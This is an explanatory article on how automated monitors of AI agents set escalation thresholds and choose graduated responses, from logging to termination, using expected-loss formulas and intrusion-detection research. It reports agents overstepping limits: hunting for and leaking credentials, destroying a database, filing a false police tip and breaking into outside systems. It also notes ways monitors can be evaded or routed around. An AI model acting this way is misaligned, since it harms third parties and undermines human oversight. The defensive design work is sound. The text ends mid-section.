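# Graduated sanctions and escalation thresholds for automated agent monitors

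## What an agent monitor sees and what it can do

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that works on a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, querying databases and sending messages. An agent monitor is separate software, often also a language model, that reads those actions and can respond by writing a log entry, issuing a warning, blocking a command, removing some of the agent's permissions or ending the run. Under graduated sanctions, the monitor responds more strongly as suspicious actions become more severe or more numerous. An escalation threshold is the score or count at which it moves to a stronger response. Thresholds are hard to choose because the monitor has incomplete evidence and the agent is usually doing what its user asked.

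Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing deployment script. Partway through, the company's package server rejects the agent's login. The agent searches the machine's configuration files and environment variables (settings that often hold passwords and access tokens) for another credential and finds a token that belongs to a different project. A few steps later, it writes a command that would upload its debugging notes, including the token, to a public web page.

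This session is invented, but its steps have precedents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the monitor the company built for its coding agent, reports that one agent hit an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. Another agent tried to share a script through GitHub's public snippet service, and a third uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a close parallel, in which a coding assistant could not find its configuration file, read all the environment variables on the machine and leaked live passwords.

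One simple rule would end the session at the first suspicious action, which here is the search for credentials. But a developer may well have left the right token in a configuration file and expect the agent to find it. Monitors make this kind of error often enough to matter. Anthropic's blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. If such errors fall independently, a harmless session of 200 actions has a 55% chance of containing at least one, so the rule would kill more than half of these sessions. (The errors probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would spare some users and make the tool useless to others.)

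The opposite rule, logging everything for a person to read later, is too slow. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* is about a coding agent that allegedly did this. In the invented session, the developer could learn from the log which token to revoke, but the token would already be on a public page. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had this problem when agents in one of its cyber evaluations took sustained action against real people, which was outside their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists real-time monitoring among the three changes the institute made before resuming them.

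A better policy for the coding agent would allow the search, or block it with an explanation, and record it either way. When the agent attempts the upload, the monitor would refuse it and call a person. The earlier search makes the upload look much worse. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) builds its framework on this dependence on earlier actions. Its policies take the agent's identity, its path so far, its proposed next action and the state of the organisation, and return a probability that the action would break a rule.

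### Basic terms

The examples below come from the session above or use invented counts.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A program that pursues a task by choosing and taking actions | The coding assistant that is fixing the script |
| Action | One step by which the agent affects or queries the world, usually a tool call | The search through the environment variables |
| Session | One continuous run of an agent on a task | Everything from the developer's request to the attempted upload |
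| Monitor | Software that reads an agent's actions and can respond to them | A second language model that receives each command before it runs |
| Flag | The monitor's mark that a single action looks suspicious | A mark against the credential search |
| Alarm | A signal that the evidence in a session has reached a threshold and calls for a response | A message to the engineer on call after the upload attempt |
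| False-positive rate | The share of harmless actions, or of harmless sessions, that the monitor flags | 4 flags among 1,000 harmless actions: 0.4% per action |
| False-negative rate, or miss rate | The share of harmful actions, or of harmful sessions, that the monitor does not flag | 1 unflagged upload among 10 harmful ones: 10% per action |
| Base rate | The share of all sessions that are harmful, before any evidence | 1 harmful session in 1,000: 0.1% |
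| Precision | The share of alarms that are true | 5 harmful sessions behind 20 alarms: 25% |

A false-positive rate means little unless the reader knows whether it is measured per action or per session. In the earlier calculation, the same monitor has a rate of 0.4% per action and 55% per session. People also confuse the false-positive rate with precision. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm, while precision is the share of alarms that are correct. When harmful sessions are rare, a monitor can have a low false-positive rate and still have low precision.

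### What a monitor reads, and when

A monitor can read any of the four kinds of text in a session. The user's messages show what the user authorised. Tool calls are the agent's actions, such as the exact upload command. Tool results are what those calls return, such as the login error, the contents of a file, or a web page. The agent's reasoning, or chain of thought, is text the model writes while it plans. In the example, it might include a line about borrowing the other project's token until the login works.

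Giving a monitor more information can make it less accurate. Anthropic's monitor receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The engineers removed the agent's own prose because an agent can generate persuasive justifications, such as a claim that the user implicitly approved the action earlier, and the monitor may accept them. They removed tool results because most hostile instructions enter a session through them, and a separate filter scans those results. The monitor did worse when they included the agent's messages and the tool results in a test on overeager actions. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Under the chosen design, if an agent tries to delete "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. The set of real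 overeager actions contained only 52 examples, and the result may not hold for an agent that conceals its purpose.

The reasoning text can help with that kind of agent. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one AI agent to review both the actions and the reasoning of another. Anthropic regards the two as complementary, because actions can reveal a problem when a model hides its reasoning, and reasoning can reveal one when the actions look harmless. It is uncertain how long this will last. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is functioning as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from the institute's tests of new models that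 many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening, some faster than the team had anticipated. Designers who base the response on the reasoning text should expect to recheck the thresholds with each new model.

The monitor's timing limits what it can achieve. A check before execution holds an action until the monitor has judged it. Only this check can prevent the first harmful step, but it delays every action it covers, and the monitor has to judge the command without seeing its result. A check during the session runs alongside the agent and can use results and combine evidence from many actions, but it may reach its verdict a few actions too late. Review after the session can use the whole record and has no deadline. It can identify a leaked token or a badly set threshold, but it cannot retract information that is already public.

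*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, sorts checks by the same three moments. It rates runtime monitoring as the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but says its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a plan. Reversibility is a sensible guide to which check an action needs. Anthropic allows edits inside the project folder without a check because they can be reviewed through version control, but it examines shell commands and web requests before they run.

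The monitor's options depend on the controls around it. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper about agents that act in the physical world, describes a fairly full set of controls. It places a governance layer between the agent's intention and its execution. This layer admits capabilities, evaluates policy, watches execution, interrupts it on an anomaly, starts a rollback, requests human approval and keeps an audit trail. A monitor that isn't connected to such controls can only write logs, however accurate it is.

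### Four causes, one policy

Anthropic's engineers distinguish four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. An overeager agent pursues the user's real goal but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by using a credential it happened to find. An agent may also make an honest mistake about what an action will affect. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports a case from July 2026 in which an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups recovered only part of the data. The third cause is prompt injection, in which an attacker diverts the agent from the user's task by planting instructions in a file, web page or tool output. Finally, the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own.

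Any of the four could produce the invented session, with exactly the same commands. An overeager agent searches for tokens because it needs to finish the job. A mistaken one takes the other project's token for its own, or the public page for an internal one. An agent could also run the same search and upload because it followed an instruction planted in a package's documentation, or because the model itself planned to get data out.

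*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026), a proposed set of rules for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, suggests inferring the cause of an agent's errors from their pattern and choosing a response to match. Random, scattered errors point to a malfunction, so the agent goes into a time-limited quarantine and the errors don't count against it, while systematic bias points to hostile intent. This test is reasonable for agents with a long record, but it needs many observations, and a monitor facing its first suspicious upload has one or two. It would also misclassify overeager agents as hostile, because their steady push towards the goal is systematic too.

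Anthropic's monitor blocks a dangerous action whatever its cause. The engineers tuned it on overeagerness and honest mistakes, because they had real examples of those, and wrote that they did not currently see misaligned models in practice. The cause still affects what happens after a block. A mistaken agent may need only a correction, but planted instructions can stay in the agent's working text and push it towards the same end again, and an overeager or misaligned agent may look for another way to do what was blocked. A survey by Dantas and colleagues describes a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and Dantas and colleagues call for replication, but it is a serious warning against assuming that a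 block resolves the problem.

This is the main argument for a graduated policy. The first response to an ambiguous action has to be mild enough to impose on an agent that has done nothing wrong, while responses to repeated attempts have to be strong enough for a hijacked agent. If a single action could do grave damage, the monitor should block it on the first attempt, because an innocent cause would not reduce the harm.

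### Intrusion detection and the commons

Agent monitors descend from two traditions. The technical one is intrusion detection, which since the 1980s has used software to watch machines and networks for signs of attack. It supplies the vocabulary of alarms, false positives and base rates, and long experience with operators who stop reading alarms because so many are false. UK AISI treats AI monitors as an addition to traditional security and network monitoring. If an alarm about a classic intruder is true, cutting the connection does little harm, because the intruder has no business on the network. Cutting off an agent can do more harm, because the agent has valid credentials and a legitimate job, and even a true alarm may concern one bad step in an otherwise useful session.

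The term "graduated sanctions" comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals without ruining them. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) drew eight design principles from institutions that had lasted for generations. Under the fifth, people who break the rules are likely to receive sanctions from other users, officials accountable to those users, or both, depending on the seriousness and context of the offence. Sanctions ranged from insignificant fines to banishment.

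The first penalties puzzled Ostrom because they were far smaller than the economics of crime recommended, which was enough to outweigh the gain from an offence. In a later chapter, *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions*, Ostrom explains that offenders, who may have broken the rule by mistake, learn from the first sanction that others noticed and still trust them. The chapter describes a farmer-run irrigation system in Nepal where a member who ignored the rules first received a verbal warning. If that failed, and three adult members agreed, they could take one of the farmer's cows to an enclosure in the middle of the village. Everyone knew whose cow it was, the village council distributed the milk, and the farmer could get the cow back for a modest fee.

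Ostrom also recorded a case in which a single violation was too harmful for leniency. In the Japanese village of Shiwa, one breach in a dike during a severe drought could do so much harm that all the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night. An agent that publishes a live token or deletes a production database can also do too much harm in one act for leniency to be appropriate.

This lends less authority to a software policy than the borrowed name might suggest. The later chapter reports that 73% of 33 studies moderately or highly supported the design principles, but that figure covers the principles as a set. The communities in the 1990 book also had stable populations whose members cared about their reputations and expected their children to inherit the land. None of this is true of agents, so each function of a sanction needs its own justification.

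### Containment, evidence and deterrence

A sanction can serve three purposes. It can contain harm, it can produce evidence about the offender, and it can deter the next offence.

Containment carries over completely to software. Once the monitor cuts off network access, any upload fails, regardless of what produced it. Johnson concludes that sanctions on agents must be access controls that the system enforces, because nobody can count on the agent to change its behavior.

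Sanctions can also produce evidence about an agent, as they do with people, and this evidence may be easier to get from agents. When a monitor blocks an action and explains why, an agent that made a mistake will often take the permitted route. If the agent instead tries to reach the same public page by another method, the monitor has a reason to escalate. Gathering evidence can conflict with containment, since killing a session ends the chance to observe it. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that after agents broke out of evaluations in the summer of 2026, the laboratories moved quickly to lock systems down, but their ability to detect a loss of control lagged behind what the agents could do.

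It is doubtful that sanctions deter agents. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) argues that forward-looking agents, especially AI systems, would avoid behaviour that accumulates penalties. It uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each gain by betraying the other. Each player's penalty depends on a count of its past defections, which can fade over time so that first mistakes are forgiven. The argument may be true of an agent that remembers its count and considers it when planning. But many agents start each session with no memory of the last, and Johnson points out that an agent sanctioned in one round may not know about it in the next. The coding assistant in Udinmwen's report repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions.

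A warning is more useful within a session, because it stays in the text the agent works from and can steer its next step. In this it resembles Ostrom's first sanction, which informed more than it punished. The people who run agents also remember earlier sessions, and at the higher levels of Johnson's scale the system notifies them so they can pause and repair the agent. Johnson tested other parts of the proposal in a simulation with 100 agents, but the simulation never used the sanctions.

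## The cost of stopping a harmless session and of missing a harmful one

Which of its responses a monitor should choose depends on the strength of the evidence and the harm each possible mistake would do. The two mistakes are a false kill, which terminates a harmless session, and a missed harm, which is damage a session does because the monitor failed to stop it in time. A designer can roughly estimate the loss from each, and a short formula combines those estimates with the probability that the session is harmful to find the response with the lowest expected loss.

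### What a false kill costs

Stopping a harmless session wastes work. If a monitor kills a coding agent two hours into a job, the developer has to find out what the agent finished, discard what it left broken and start again. Milder responses are less disruptive. A pause for approval, for example, takes a few minutes of a reviewer's attention and leaves the agent idle.

Stopping an agent partway through a transaction can do more harm than the loss of its work. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a framework developed mostly at Barclays bank for supervising agents, gives the hypothetical example of a trading agent that is terminated abruptly, leaving its positions unhedged. Traders hedge by pairing one trade with another that offsets its risk, so if the agent is stopped between the two, the bank carries the whole risk of the first. The same problem arises if an agent is stopped when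 a payment has left one account but not reached the other, or when a database is only half converted to a new format. The harm therefore depends on when the agent is stopped, and a monitor that can let it complete the second trade first will often do much less harm.

Stopping harmless sessions also drives users to switch the monitor off or approve whatever it asks about. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *Shall We Approve?* that frequent permission prompts lead to approval fatigue, and they cite Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of its coding agent's prompts. That figure does not prove carelessness, because attentive users would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly all the proposed actions were harmless.

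A designer can still price the risk that users give up on the monitor. Suppose that one false kill in 100 leads a developer to disable it for a year, that the developer runs 1,000 sessions in that year, and that one of them is harmful. If the monitor would have prevented $40,000 of damage in that session, every false kill carries a hidden cost of $400. (These numbers are invented, and few organisations will have measured theirs.)

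### What a missed harm costs

When a monitor misses a harmful session, the agent can do direct damage, such as destroying data or sending money. The severity depends partly on whether anyone can reverse the damage. Restoring a deleted file takes a few minutes if the project is under version control. A leaked password is more serious, because changing it does not undo whatever a stranger did with it.

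Delay makes many harms worse. If a leaked token exposes a company to $500 of expected damage a day, the expected total is $500 if the company finds the leak after one day and $36,000 if it takes 72 days.

Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its models had made a false tip about an unsolved murder. On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out when it filled in a tip form for unsolved murders on the Philadelphia police department's website. It made up a sighting, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything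 destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. According to the police, Anthropic notified them on 7 October and said it had discovered the incident on 28 September.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour, and describes the real-world impact of the cases found as minimal. This seems correct for the false tip, because the police system flagged it as spam and no homicide investigator received it.

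The outcome is a poor guide to how much harm the tip could have done. A filter that Anthropic did not control caught it, and officials did not explain why. Had the tip got through, detectives might have spent days on it or begun looking for somebody who fitted the description. A designer estimating the harm from this kind of action needs to average over the possible outcomes, including the worse ones. The police department called the two-month delay unacceptable, even though the tip had done no damage.

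Finding harmful sessions after the fact can be slow and take a lot of work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and broken into real systems. The search found three cases but missed a set of transcripts that the company came across in August. One of these contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged, and found no further case of similar or worse severity.

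### Choosing the response with the lowest expected loss

Four quantities are enough for a basic rule:

- p is the probability that the session is harmful, which the monitor estimates from the actions so far.
- H is the harm, in dollars, that a harmful session would go on to do if the monitor did nothing.
- e is the share of H that a given response prevents.
- K is what that response costs a harmless session.

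If the session is harmful, the response leaves a share 1 − e of the harm, so this case contributes pH(1 − e) to the expected loss. If the session is harmless, which has probability 1 − p, the response costs K. Adding the two gives

expected loss = pH(1 − e) + (1 − p)K

The monitor calculates this for every response it has and takes the one with the lowest result.

This example uses invented numbers and returns to the coding agent that searched for credentials and found another project's token. A harmful session of this kind does $50,000 of damage, and the monitor can respond in four ways.

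| Response | Share of harm prevented (e) | Cost to a harmless session (K) |
|---|---|---|
| Log: record the action and do nothing else | 0 | $0 |
| Hold: pause the action until a person decides | 0.5 | $2 |
| Restrict: remove some of the agent's permissions | 0.8 | $40 |
| Terminate: end the session | 1 | $400 |

The expected losses at four values of p are as follows.

| Probability that the session is harmful | Log | Hold | Restrict | Terminate | Best response |
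|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | $2.50 | $3.25 | $40.50 | $400 | Log |
| 0.1% | $50 | $27 | $50 | $400 | Hold |
| 1% | $500 | $252 | $140 | $396 | Restrict |
| 5% | $2,500 | $1,252 | $538 | $380 | Terminate |

A designer usually wants the values of p at which the best response changes. At such a point, two neighbouring responses have the same expected loss. Write e₁ and K₁ for the weaker response and e₂ and K₂ for the stronger. Setting their losses equal and rearranging gives

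p / (1 − p) = (K₂ − K₁) / (H × (e₂ − e₁))

The numerator on the right-hand side is the extra cost that the stronger response imposes on a harmless session, and the denominator is the extra harm it prevents in a harmful one. For the step from hold to restrict, the extra cost is $38 and the harm prevented is 0.3 × $50,000, or $15,000. The ratio is 0.0025, so p is about 0.25%. The next table gives all three switching points, and the equivalent points for a session that could do only $1,000 of damage.

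| Step | Switching point if H = $50,000 | Switching point if H = $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Log to hold | 0.008% | 0.4% |
| Hold to restrict | 0.25% | 11% |
| Restrict to terminate | 3.5% | 64% |

With $50,000 at stake, the monitor should terminate a session even if it is 96% likely to be harmless. Suppose 20 sessions each have a 5% chance of being harmful, so that on average one of them is. Terminating all 20 costs the 19 harmless ones $400 each, or $7,600. Restricting all 20 costs the harmless ones $760 in total but lets the harmful one do $10,000 of damage, for a total of $10,760. With only $1,000 at stake, restriction lets through $200 of damage, for a total of $960, while termination still costs $7,600.

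These switching points can change a lot when K changes. If users who disable the monitor add $400 to the cost of each false kill, as in the earlier estimate, the termination point rises from 3.5% to 7%. If an agent is halfway through a pair of trades and stopping it there would cost $20,000, the point rises to 67%, then falls again once the second trade is complete. H also changes during a session. It should include only future harm, because no response can prevent damage already done.

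Some responses are never worth using. Suppose restriction cost a harmless session $250, perhaps because the agent can do almost nothing without the permissions it loses. Restriction would then be better than a hold only when p is above 1.6%, but termination would be better than restriction from 1.5% upwards, so restriction would never be the best choice. To check for this, a designer can plot each response on a graph, with e on the horizontal axis and K on the vertical axis, and draw a straight line between the responses on either side of the one being tested. If the middle response lies above the line, the monitor should skip it.

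With these numbers, restriction is not worth having once it costs more than about $241. The test does not depend on H, so a response level that fails it still fails when the stakes are higher. The hold is harder to rule out. At its price of $2, it is worth having as long as the reviewer stops at least 4% of the harm. At its original effectiveness, it is worth having up to a price of $25, which pays for 15 minutes of a reviewer's time at $100 an hour.

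### Cost models in intrusion detection

Security researchers worked out much of this for network attacks more than twenty years ago. John Gaffney and Jacob Ulvila showed in 2001 how to calculate the expected cost of running a detector at a given setting, and *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) extended the method to combinations of detectors. Ulvila and Gaffney showed that a detector's worth depends on how common attacks are and on the ratio C between the cost of a missed intrusion and the cost of a false alarm, as well as on its detection and false-alarm rates. The area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate, which evaluators often used at the time to compare detectors, is therefore not a valid measure of that worth.

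Write α for the probability of an alarm in a harmless session and β for the probability that the detector misses an intrusion. With the cost of one false alarm as the unit, the expected cost per session is

min{Cβp, (1 − α)(1 − p)} + min{C(1 − β)p, α(1 − p)}

The first term covers sessions without an alarm, and the second covers sessions with one. In each case, the operator either ignores the session or responds as if it were an intrusion, whichever has the lower cost. It can therefore be right to ignore an alarm, or to respond when there is none.

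Ulvila and Gaffney worked through a case with C = 500, using a 1998 test that simulated the traffic of an air force base and contained 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions. At its best setting, one detector caught 72% of intrusions and raised an alarm in 0.015% of harmless sessions, so only about one alarm in four would be true. The operator should still respond to every alarm, because with C = 500 a response is justified once the probability of an intrusion exceeds 0.2%. The detector stops being useful if more than 0.71% of sessions are intrusions. The 28% it misses would then do so much harm that the operator should treat every session as an intrusion, with or without an alarm.

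The coding example has the same property. If one session in 1,000 were harmful, p would be 0.1% before the agent did anything. That is above the switching point of 0.008%, so the monitor should hold every session from the start. A designer who gets this result should first recheck the inputs. Two dollars may be a reasonable estimate of the cost of an occasional hold but far too low when holds are constant, because reviewers tire.

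In *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (2002), Lee, Fan and colleagues built a working detector that compared an attack's damage cost with its response cost. They assigned relative costs to the attacks in the 1998 data. An attack that won full control of a machine had a damage cost of 100 and a response cost of 40 or 60, depending on the technique. A probe, which only gathers information about a network, had a damage cost of 2 and a response cost of 5 or 7, so the system just logged it. The damage cost also rose with the importance of the target, so a denial-of-service attack, which makes a machine unavailable to its users, counted for 150 against a firewall and 60 against a Unix workstation. A false alarm that cut off a legitimate connection could carry a penalty equal to the damage cost of a denial-of-service attack on the same machine, since the user lost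 access either way. The penalty for wrongly stopping an agent should be set the same way.

Lee and colleagues measured how much of the possible saving each model achieved, on a scale from ignoring every attack (0%) to predicting every attack perfectly and responding only when the damage would cost more than the response (100%). Models that responded to everything they detected achieved 71% to 79%. When the same models compared the two costs before responding, they achieved 88% to 96%. All of them had error rates below 0.2%, and a lower error rate did not reliably mean a lower cost. The cost figures were partly circular, though, because the team suggests putting damage and response on one scale by first deciding which attacks deserve no response, then giving those attacks a response cost above their damage cost. Part of the gain may therefore reflect how closely the system followed a policy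 the team had already chosen.

Their model includes the cost of a response even when the alarm is true, whereas the rule above applies K only to harmless sessions. That simpler rule suits intruders better than agents, because stopping an agent can lose useful work even when the alarm is true. If K applies to every session, the switching point becomes (K₂ − K₁) / (H × (e₂ − e₁)). With $50,000 at stake, the termination point only moves from 3.5% to 3.6%. With $1,000 at stake, it is 180%, so termination is not worthwhile even if the session is certainly harmful. Restriction leaves only $200 of harm, and termination costs $360 more than restriction.

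Mitrokotsa, Dimitrakakis and Douligeris (2008), in *Intrusion Detection Using Cost-Sensitive Classification*, give the general form of the rule, which is to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. They note that it extends easily to cases where the possible decisions differ from the possible states of the world, as when a monitor has four responses to a session that is either harmful or harmless. Their experiments show how much the method depends on good estimates of p. On test data without new kinds of attack, cost-based decisions lowered the average cost of one statistical model from 0.085 to 0.071, but raised that of a simpler model from 0.22 to 0.38. The simpler model treats every feature of a connection as independent, and Mitrokotsa and colleagues attribute the increase to this assumption, which was false for their data. An agent monitor that gives a probability of 5% to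 sessions that are harmful 0.5% of the time would kill sessions that it should only restrict.

Intrusion researchers generally assumed that a missed attack costs more than a false alarm. Wang and colleagues take the opposite view in the part of their framework that checks an agent's sequence of actions against fixed rules. They designed this part to let some violations pass so that it would never halt a legitimate workflow by mistake, an error they say is often more costly. Both positions are defensible because the ratio of the two costs depends on the deployment. Ulvila and Gaffney advise organisations to estimate costs from their own experience rather than from industry surveys.

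### Uncertain harm and losses to other people

H is the hardest of the four quantities to estimate, because a few disasters can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose that 99 of 100 harmful sessions each do $1,000 of damage and the other does $4.9 million. The average is then about $50,000. The rule requires this average, so a designer who used the typical figure of $1,000 would set the termination threshold at 64% instead of 3.5%.

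Past incidents will often give a misleading estimate of H. In this invented case, a company that had recorded 50 harmful sessions would have a 60% chance of never having seen the expensive kind, in which case it would estimate H at $1,000 from its records. Lee and colleagues warn that attempts to put a number on every factor usually give misleading results, and recommend judging relative sizes instead. That seems right for the inputs, but a monitor still needs a threshold. One reasonable compromise is to calculate the switching points for a low, a middling and a high value of H. If the same response is best at all three values, the uncertainty does not affect the choice. If the response changes, the designer should find out more about the worst outcomes before refining anything else. It also helps to estimate H separately for each class of action, since an agent that can reach only a test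 database has much smaller worst-case losses than one with production credentials.

Adding up expected dollars also treats a 1% chance of losing $5 million as equal to a certain loss of $50,000. A small company should not treat them as equal if losing $5 million would bankrupt it. It can raise H above the average, which lowers every threshold, or remove the agent's access to the most dangerous actions.

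The formula also adds together losses that fall on different people. When the monitor stops a harmless session, the developer bears most of the loss. The company that runs the agent pays for reviewers and loses customers if the monitor annoys them. A missed harmful session may hurt somebody who has never heard of the agent, as would have happened if Philadelphia detectives had followed the false tip. Claude's break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests also affected outsiders, because the systems it entered belonged to other organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

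An operator that counts only its own losses will set its thresholds too high. If outsiders bear $49,000 of a $50,000 harm, the operator counts only $1,000 and will terminate a session only when the probability of harm reaches 64%. Liability could make the operator count some of these outside losses, but only for harms that someone discovers and traces to the agent. An auditor should ask whose losses are included in H, the cost of missing a harmful session, and in K, the cost of stopping a harmless one. Wang and colleagues tuned their system to minimise the operators' time plus the cost of false blocks. They treat missed harm as a separate aim and leave it out of that sum, so a reader cannot tell how many wrongful blocks they would accept to prevent one violation.

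### Harms that call for a prohibition

Some actions are better forbidden outright than judged on the evidence each time. Suppose an action could do $5 million of irreversible damage, and forbidding it would cost the average harmless session $5, because few sessions need it. The prohibition is worthwhile if more than one session in a million would otherwise do the damage. No monitor can estimate p, the probability that a session is harmful, that finely, but the designer only needs to be confident that the true figure is above one in a million. The prohibition applies the expected-loss rule once, in advance, to a case where the best response hardly depends on the evidence.

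When actions are reversible, a monitor can instead let them happen and undo the bad ones. Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs each shell command inside a sealed copy of the agent's workspace, records its effects and uses a separate model to judge whether they fit the user's task. If they don't, Caper restores the workspace to its earlier state and gives the agent the reason, so the agent can try a safer route. A wrongful block is less disruptive this way, because the session loses only one command and can continue. Running the command first also gives the model better evidence to judge. In tests where the researchers hid destructive code inside ordinary-looking tools, 7.8% of dangerous tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of the matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

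A rollback cannot retrieve data that has already left the machine. Wu and colleagues therefore turned off outgoing network traffic inside the sandbox instead of trying to estimate its harm. Caper still records each attempted connection and its destination, so the approver can see where the data would have gone. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic similarly cut live web access for its internal evaluations after the false tip and related incidents.

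Prohibitions also have drawbacks. An agent without a network connection cannot download software packages or read current documentation, and users who need these things will look for a way around the ban. Exceptions can reduce these problems. Wu and colleagues note that a system like theirs could allow access to package registries, because anything downloaded from a registry goes into the workspace and is removed by a rollback.

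A prohibition also covers only what its author thought to include. Claude's instructions in the Philadelphia case already listed prohibitions, but submitting a tip form was not among them. A rule that blocked submissions to all outside websites except approved ones would have stopped the tip, even if nobody had foreseen a police form. That rule would have worked better as a browser control than as an instruction to the model.

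## The range of responses, from logging to termination

The monitor in the coding example could choose from four responses. The table lists ten, roughly in order of how much they restrict the agent.

| Response | Harm it can stop | Cost to a harmless session | Can the monitor undo it? | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | None at the time | Almost none | Nothing to undo | What the agent does without interference |
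| Warn the agent | Errors the agent is willing to correct | A few seconds, and perhaps excess caution later | Partly, because the warning stays in the agent's text | Whether the agent changes course |
| Deny one action, with a reason | That action | One lost step and a detour | Yes, by allowing the action later | Which route the agent takes next |
| Hold for approval | The action, if the reviewer judges it correctly | A wait and some of a person's time | Yes, by releasing the action | What the reviewer knows about the task |
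| Slow down | Harm that grows with the number of actions | A longer run | Yes, at once | Little, but more time to judge |
| Remove tools or make them read-only | Anything that needs those tools | All work that needs them | Yes, by restoring access | Attempts to use the missing tools |
| Isolate with simulated tool results | All outside effects | All real work from then on | Only by going back to a saved state | What the agent would have done |
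| Pause | All further actions while it lasts | Delay, and perhaps expired logins | Usually | None from the agent, but time to read the record |
| Terminate | All further actions in the session | Unsaved work and the agent's working text | No | None |
| Revoke credentials | Any use of the agent's access, including by a thief | Access for every session that shares the credentials | Yes, by issuing new ones | Later attempts to use the old ones |

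Few deployments need all ten responses. A designer can estimate each one's expected loss, as in the coding example, and drop those whose loss is never the lowest.

### How the responses work

Logging does not disturb the agent, so it gives the clearest picture of what the agent would do without intervention. A warning leaves the decision to the agent. That may be enough if the agent has mistaken a public page for an internal one, but an agent following planted instructions can ignore it. A denial blocks the action whether or not the agent cooperates. The reason given for the denial should name the rule and a permitted alternative, such as attaching the debugging notes to the company's own ticket. It should leave out the suspicion score and the threshold, which would help a hostile agent but not an honest one.

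A hold passes the decision to a person, who may have information the monitor lacks, such as whether the two projects share a token on purpose. The reviewer needs the exact command and its destination, because the agent's summary may be wrong. Holds can fail. Microsoft reports that its red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, saw approval prompts ignored in some cases and bypassed in others by a policy stored in an agent's poisoned memory.

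Slowing an agent down limits harm that builds up over many actions. If the coding agent that allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds had been limited to one deletion a second, it would have removed only 103 files in that time, and somebody might have stopped it. The same limit would stretch a legitimate clean-up of 48,000 files to more than 13 hours. The limit has to apply to deletions rather than commands, because a single command can remove thousands of files. Slowing an agent down does not prevent harm done in one action, such as a single upload.

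When a monitor removes tools, it should remove the ones the agent would need to cause the suspected harm. Read-only access keeps an agent from destroying a database, but the agent can still leak data if it can send what it reads. In the invented session, the monitor should remove network access and could let the agent keep editing the script.

Isolation moves the agent into a sealed environment where its tools return realistic results but have no outside effect. This may yield the best evidence of any response, because the monitor can watch the agent attempt an entire suspicious upload without risk. But isolation can also disrupt a harmless session. The agent may work for hours without changing anything in the real system, then tell the developer that the deployment succeeded. Its context also fills with false results, so the monitor can't just reconnect it to the real tools. The simulation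 also has to be convincing, and an outside website is much harder to fake than a project folder is to copy. An agent that noticed the simulation might behave well until it was back in the real system.

A pause stops the agent as completely as termination does, but lets it resume later. It is usually the better choice if a person can look at the session soon. Termination makes more sense when nobody can, or when the agent's context contains planted instructions that would steer it again when it resumed.

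Ending a session does not cancel the access tokens it used. If the agent has already published one, a stranger can still use it, and only revoking the token prevents this. How fast revocation works depends on how the organisation grants access. In the system Microsoft documents, an agent requests a token from an identity service, receives one only if it meets the organisation's conditions, and then presents it to the file store or other resource. Blocking the agent at the identity service stops new tokens, but an existing token may keep working until it expires unless the resource checks again, so tokens should have short lifetimes.

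### MI9's containment levels and risk tiers

Wang and colleagues give MI9, the framework from Barclays, four levels of containment:

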